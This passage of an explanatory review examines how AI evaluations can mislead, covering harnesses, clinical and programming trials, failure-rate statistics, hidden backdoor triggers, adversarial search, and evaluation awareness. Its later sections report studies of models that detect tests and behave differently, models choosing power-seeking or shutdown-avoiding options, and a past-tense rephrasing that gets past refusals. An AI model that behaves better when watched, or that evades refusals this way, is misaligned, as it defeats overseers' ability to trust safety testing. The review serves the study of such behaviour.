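| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
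|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At the same effort, the choice of harness changed scores by 36 to 81 points. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

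Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the apparent gain came from Astra's use of a different harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The Standard score is the better guide for choosing between companies' models, but someone who will use Astra through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may learn more from the Provider Adapter score, because those products keep the reasoning and use compaction. A firm that writes its own harness could get either result or something in between. Neither score is strong evidence of how well a model does office work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out.

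Tools also affect a model's performance. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check those predictions against the game. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It does not compare them directly with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools.

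### Computing time

Many current models can use more or less computation on a problem before answering, usually by varying how much intermediate reasoning they generate. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from extra computation on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

How much Astra gained from extra reasoning depended on the harness. On the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so extra reasoning made little difference. One possible explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning needs more effort to recover it. On the Standard harness, however, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, for reasons that are unclear.

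A tester with a fixed computing budget measures what a model can do within that budget, and a user with a larger one may get more out of the model. This also complicates some rules that use the amount of training computation to decide which models need closer attention. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computation when the model runs, which leaves the training figure unchanged.

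### Patients, students and clinicians

A model's good answer helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, members of the public used chatbots to make medical decisions. The models did well on their own, but the people using them did not. A user has to mention the symptoms that matter, then pick out the right part of the reply and follow it. Tests that give the model a complete, well-written case leave out both steps.

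Users with more training can benefit greatly from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others. Medical students probably know better than most people which findings to type in and which suggestions to doubt. The two studies also used different tasks, so the contrast between them only suggests that training made the difference.

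Naming a disease correctly in an exercise also doesn't guarantee that a patient will get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the electronic record system with or without help from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI help and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the AI caused harm. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that any improvement would have been hard to detect, and the researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

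Bengio and colleagues cite 300,000 medical interactions as an example of the evaluation gap and call them real, but Hippocratic AI, the company that makes the AI agent involved, describes them as test calls by clinicians it had hired. The interactions come from *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a study of an agent that talks to patients about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters but does not diagnose. More than 6,000 American nurses and physicians evaluated over 307,000 calls across four versions of the system.

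The results are also more encouraging than the citation suggests. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.8%, 98.8% and finally 99.4%. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. So the study is mainly evidence that large-scale testing by experts can find errors and help a company fix them before wider use.

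Tests in which nurses play patients cannot show how an AI agent copes with real patients. A nurse knows which details matter and probably describes them clearly. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which draws on more than 115 million live interactions between patients and AI, describes calls with poor audio, in which people hint at what they want or change language halfway through. According to the paper, signals from live calls reveal kinds of failure that curated data miss. Hired testers could imitate some of this, but they would first have to know what to imitate.

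### Programmers

Researchers can also study how users affect performance in programming, where they can time the work. Between February and June 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The developers listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose an AI code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

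The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Users' satisfaction with a tool is therefore weak evidence that it saves time.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

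METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would presumably have saved the most time on these tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made the time per task hard to record.

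After the follow-up, METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than the 2025 trial found, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate for current tools. But the follow-up did not produce a dependable figure to replace it. Deployment itself had made the effect harder to measure, because developers had grown so used to the tools that many would no longer work without them for a comparison.

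In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Because every participant used AI, the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

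Faster programming does not always mean more finished software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by MIT and Wharton School researchers of data on more than 100,000 developers. With AI agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attribute the difference to "human bottlenecks". An engineer interviewed for the article pointed to testing and review, which still need people.

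A manager would think the model transformative after counting lines of code, but might think it mediocre after counting releases. Holmes and colleagues warn against treating an outcome as the model's performance when that outcome depends on the workflow, the incentives or how people use the system. A better model would do little for a company whose reviewers already have more code than they can read.

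### Why a test can understate a dangerous ability

In many of the results above, the conditions of use improved performance, although real use can also involve careless questions, missing information and tired readers. Retained reasoning and compaction together nearly tripled one model's score, and access to a model more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses among medical students.

Whether this is good news depends on the ability. Let $a(k)$ be how well a model performs a task in setup $k$, where a setup includes the prompt, training, harness, budget and user. For a useful ability, what matters is roughly the average over the setups people really use:

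$$U = \sum_k w(k)\, a(k)$$

Here $w(k)$ is the share of use in setup $k$. A test measures $a(k_0)$ for a single setup $k_0$. The result overstates $U$ if the testers were more skilled than most users, as in the Oxford study, and understates it if the test harness was worse than the product's.

For a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into computer networks, the average is a poor guide, because a single capable attacker can do great harm. The relevant quantity is closer to the best performance that any malicious user could obtain:

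$$D = \max_{k \in K} a(k)$$

$K$ is the set of setups such a user can reach. If the tested setup $k_0$ is one of them, then $a(k_0)$ cannot be greater than $D$. Apart from chance variation in the measurement, the test therefore gives a lower limit on the danger, and the actual danger may be much higher. Attackers can try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that works, whereas testers often report an average.

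A test can also overstate what attackers could do. Testers sometimes switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do, but an outsider who uses it through the company's servers may be unable to switch them off. With an open-weight model, $K$ is much larger, because anyone with the equipment can fine-tune the model and build a new harness for it.

Testers looking for dangerous abilities therefore need to work hard to get a model's best performance, using good tools, a generous budget and people who know the field. Even then, a model may perform below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. A low score from a plain harness is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex already used the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

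## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even if a system passes 10,000 tests with a realistic harness and realistic users, testers cannot conclude that it never fails. The number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can claim, and a widely used system can fail many times a day at a rate too low for them to notice.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails a test, and suppose the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure on the next. The system passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean run solves

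$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ independent tests without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

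After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that test record is consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
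| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three full days of real use. A small release is attractive partly because 1% of those users would supply a million real cases a day. One failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 47,000 failures a day.

The rule also depends on conditions that AI tests often fail to meet. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 questions, each paraphrased 100 ways, and failure depends mostly on the question, then the testers have run closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound is closer to 3%. Graders also have to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Finally, the tests have to resemble real use, which is the hardest condition to meet.

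### Cars and aircraft

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

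The 275 million miles is also a best case. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths, and that the same fleet would need 400 years to drive them. Safer cars would take even longer to measure. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported for every 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Test driving can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about fatal ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road.

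Airliner software has to meet a much stricter standard, commonly fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

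In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

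Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement still requires impractically long tests. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so removing the remaining ones takes longer and helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

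Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests, even a long run without failures, because a repair can introduce a fault that did not exist during those tests. Similarly, training a language model further for one purpose can change its answers elsewhere, as happened with the models trained to sound warm.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 days. With ten inputs a second and the same testing speed, it would take over a million years. They doubted that many real systems would benefit, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input. But the comparison shows that what matters is the number of tests relative to the number of uses. If a laboratory consults an AI model only a few times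 a year, developers could easily test it more times than it will ever be used. They could not do this for a popular chatbot.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They start with an observer who has no opinion about the software's reliability and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is then

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

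After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. More generally, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

The people who write industry standards know about this problem but have not solved it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also notes that it is very difficult to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft aviation standard that set no numerical targets for software errors because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. The aviation authorities relied on good engineering practice and documentation instead.

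### Tests drawn from the wrong distribution

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves safely unless its input has a particular feature, called a *trigger*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the frequency of the trigger in the tests and $\delta$ its frequency in use. For example, a self-driving car that cannot handle snow might encounter it in very few tests but then operate in a place where it snows all winter.

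Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 test inputs but in half of real ones. The probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

So about 90% of the time, the testers would see no failures. They could correctly claim a failure rate below 0.03% on inputs like theirs, yet the system would then fail on half of the inputs it received in use. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, they would need about 300,000 tests, which is the rule of three again with $\varepsilon$ in place of the failure rate.

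Srivastava also proves that no better analysis of the same results would help. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers unless the trigger is present.

1. A single random test can tell the two models apart only if it contains the trigger, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ at most.
2. All $m$ tests therefore lack the trigger with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and in that case the results are the same for both models.
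3. The real risks of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$, where $L$ is the extra harm when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. An estimate that has to be the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them.

For at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is then at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With the numbers above and $L = 1$, this comes to about 0.11. No matter how the testers analyse their 10,000 results, their estimate of the risk will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the models.

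The theorem assumes that the testers see only the model's outputs, draw their tests at random and have no data from real use. It also assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of the problem without the trigger. Srivastava says that the result covers the worst models that could exist and does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Many real weaknesses also show up to some degree in other conditions. A car that drives badly in heavy snow will probably also have some trouble in sleet, and an attentive tester might notice.

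Testers can also choose each new test based on earlier answers, and Srivastava's result is much weaker in that case. The lower limit on the error becomes $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$, about two in a million with the same numbers. Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs at random in the proof, so on average they are as rare in use as in the tests. The proof therefore does not show that a determined search would miss a trigger that is common in real use. To show that, Srivastava has to assume something like a secret code that the model can check and somebody outside can produce, but the testers cannot compute. This assumption reasonably describes a deliberate backdoor, but not a natural trigger such as snow.

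If testers can identify the trigger, they can usually account for it. For example, they can test in snow on purpose and weight the result by how often they expect snow in use. They can also draw test inputs from real past conversations, which makes the mix of inputs closer to the mix in use. The theorem applies in full when somebody has hidden the trigger or nobody has thought of it. A model that can recognise a test might also behave differently when the signs of testing are gone. The trigger would then be the absence of those signs, and it would be present almost all the time in use.

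### Searching for failures

Testers can search for a failure deliberately instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. In an *adversarial search*, they choose a behaviour they want to rule out, such as giving instructions for making a poison, and a way to score how close each answer comes to it. They try a batch of prompts, keep the ones that score highest and alter them by hand, with another language model or with an optimisation program. They repeat this until the system fails or the budget runs out. Some researchers fine-tune the model itself to bring out the behaviour.

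A search can find a failure in a few hundred attempts when random sampling would need millions. But a successful search shows only that the failure is possible. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, perhaps because they depend on a strange string of characters that no user would type. It can also miss common failures if it varies the wrong part of the input or stops improving at a mediocre prompt. For example, a search that never put a request into the past tense would not have found that this can get past a refusal, however many prompts it tried.

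It is also hard to estimate a failure rate from an unsuccessful search. The rule of three does not apply, because the prompts were not a random sample of real use. Ten thousand failed attacks by skilled people are probably better evidence of safety than ten thousand ordinary questions, but there is no formula for how much better.

Search is therefore better suited to dangerous abilities, where the worst case matters more than the average, than to ordinary errors, such as wrong advice about a common medicine.

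### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a method for estimating rare risks from a small sample of questions. A single answer either shows a bad behaviour or does not, but every question has some underlying probability of producing it, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A question that draws out a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost always look harmless if testers ask it once. By measuring these probabilities, testers can learn something from near misses. The method has five steps:

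1. Draw a sample of $m$ questions, say 1,000, from the kind of questions the system will receive.
2. Estimate each question's elicitation probability $p_i$. The testers can sample many answers and count, or, if they care about one specific answer, compute its probability directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
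5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest question among the $n$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits the scores.

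In a made-up example with 1,000 test questions, the question at the top 1% mark has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one at the top 0.1% mark has a probability of one in 10,000. Between the two, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, or one in 60. A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

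To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

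A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some estimates missed by much more. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The researchers' simpler alternative, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

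Most of these results are for the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key word. The average error was about a factor of 1.5, but these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error when it is measured as a factor. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

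The riskiest question is not always the main concern, because small probabilities add up. If people ask $n$ questions once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a bad answer. Their forecasts of the total risk, based on 1,000 requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

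The researchers also tried the method on a problem without attackers. A language model wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers tested whether some of these prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers would most need a forecast when no prompt in the sample produces the bad choice more than half the time. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with average errors of 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve. A model may also behave differently with real tools than it does in multiple-choice questions.

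The method fits its line to ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight-line pattern begins. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Using 1,000 test questions to predict a single day of 100 million uses means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at such scales, but they could not check because doing so would take millions or billions of questions.

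They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses. The method would also fail on a trigger like Srivastava's snow if none of the 1,000 questions contained it. The ten highest scores would then carry no information about the trigger, and the line could look smooth but miss a serious problem.

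Extrapolation can also guide the search for failures. In another experiment, the researchers used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the choice made a large difference, they were right 79% of the time.

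### What knowledge of the system's structure adds

Testers who know how a system works may not need to rely entirely on tests of its behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini show how much this knowledge would have to contribute. In a simple version of their formula, evidence from before the test counts as $b$ extra hours of failure-free running:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}$$

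An engineer who has tested a system for 1,000 hours would need other evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours of testing to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. The engineer would therefore have to be almost convinced that the system was this reliable before the test began.

A developer's good record seldom justifies that much confidence in its next product. If a method has produced $n$ successful products and no failures, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that the next one will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, and even that assumes the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineers have no convincing measure of how alike two products are. There seems to be no such measure for successive AI models either, and developers release new models largely because they can do new things.

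Knowledge of the separate parts can help more. Suppose a company adds a filter that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them. If the chatbot passes 30,000 tests, the company can claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 answers. If the testers then collect 300 bad answers by adversarial search and the filter stops every one, they can claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together the two results suggest that fewer than one answer in a million is both bad and unfiltered. A test of the whole system would need three million clean answers to support the same claim. (Each bound has its own 5% allowance for bad luck, so the confidence in the combined claim is nearer 90%.)

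This works only if the 300 bad answers resemble the ones that would occur in use. A convenient collection of other harmful text is not an adequate substitute, because the chatbot and the filter may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. A disguised request that gets past a chatbot may well get past its filter for the same reason. If the filter misses half of those cases, the combined bound is one in 20,000.

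Testers could also look inside the model with a *probe*, which uses the model's internal workings to detect whether the hidden trigger is active. In principle, this avoids waiting for a rare failure, but Srivastava's analysis of the method requires a probe of known accuracy and samples from real use, which a developer often lacks before release. Srivastava's formula for correcting the probe's mistakes is also wrong in some cases. If the probe is right 90% of the time, and the trigger is present in one input in ten and always causes harm, the formula gives a chance of harm on triggered inputs of about 56% instead of 100%.

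The most dependable use of structure is to remove a possibility. A chatbot with no connection to an email account cannot send an email, whatever anyone types. A tester only needs to confirm that the connection is absent. Mathematical proofs can give similar assurance for some simple components, but a proof applies to a description of the component and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

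Engineers can also design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would be enough to support the 1-in-10,000 figure.

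## Why test behaviour differs from behaviour in use, and how deployment can be simulated

To learn how often a system will fail in use, a developer needs to run enough tests that resemble use, but most safety tests don't resemble it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the tests cover too few situations, testers choose many of the prompts because they are hard, and models can often tell a test from a real conversation. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, instead had new models respond to real conversations that people had held with older ones.

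### Hard prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI's safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it produced disallowed sexual content in about 0.11% of replies, a rate some 60 times lower. For harassment, the two figures were 21% and 0.06%, a ratio of more than 300. Because the ratio differs so much between categories, a developer cannot divide the test result by a fixed number to get the rate in use.

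Hard prompts are still good for finding weaknesses, but they often don't show whether a new model will behave better or worse in use than the last. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The extremism prompts showed no difference between the four models, because none of them gave any unsafe answers. In use, however, extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, although the GPT-5.2 figure is based on very few cases.

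### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A broader set of prompts would not help if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised that its input came from a test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Researchers have measured whether models can recognise tests, whether they mention it, and whether they then behave differently. These are separate findings, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

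Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model beat the older ones. The researchers chose the most revealing questions for each model separately, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted.

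Williams and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they studied GPT-5.2. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

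Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the distinction between testing and real use inside six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts to get a direction, then scored other prompts along it. At the best layer of each model, this score separated real chat messages from the questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7, and randomly chosen directions did not work as well. However, the score may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and chat messages.

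### Whether they say so

The same open-weight models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from the honesty test and used another model to look for signs of test awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. The internal score hardly predicted which answers would contain such signs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no remarks about being tested from most open-weight models, even in scenarios designed to bring out misconduct by AI agents.

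Some commercial models comment on being tested much more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable.

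### Whether their behaviour changes

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which spoken awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour. But according to the summary in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a May 2026 Goodfire paper by Aranguri and Bloom found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes the models look safer than they are.

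*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment that provides more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the model instead of only observing it. They suppressed several internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suppressing that feature might also make the model less careful in general, so recognising the test may not account for the whole effect.

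How a model interprets a test also seems to affect its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examines the reasoning that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote before answering risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Reducing the number of remarks about tests could therefore make the model look either safer or more dangerous, depending on which remarks disappeared.

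A model may behave differently in a test than in use even if its reasoning doesn't mention the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in test-like settings. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that such a difference can occur without being mentioned, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

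Evaluation awareness can also make a model look either better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks.

Testers can try to make artificial tests more convincing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built a tool that imitates realistic deployment settings. Williams and colleagues avoided much of the problem by starting with real conversations.

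### Replaying real conversations

In *deployment simulation*, a developer uses conversations with model $Y$, which is already in use, to predict how often a new model $X$ will misbehave. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with $Y$, after removing identifying details. Cut each one off just after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
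3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add anything important to the list of known misbehaviours, fix a way of detecting each one, and count. The share of replies that show a misbehaviour is the forecast for $X$.
5. If the company releases $X$, apply the same detectors to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Because the sample is random, common and odd requests appear roughly as often as they will after release, and nobody has to think of the situations in advance. The last step also gives the developer a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, which is unusual among safety tests.

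Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven of which concerned content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. An OpenAI model with a fixed set of instructions judged each reply.

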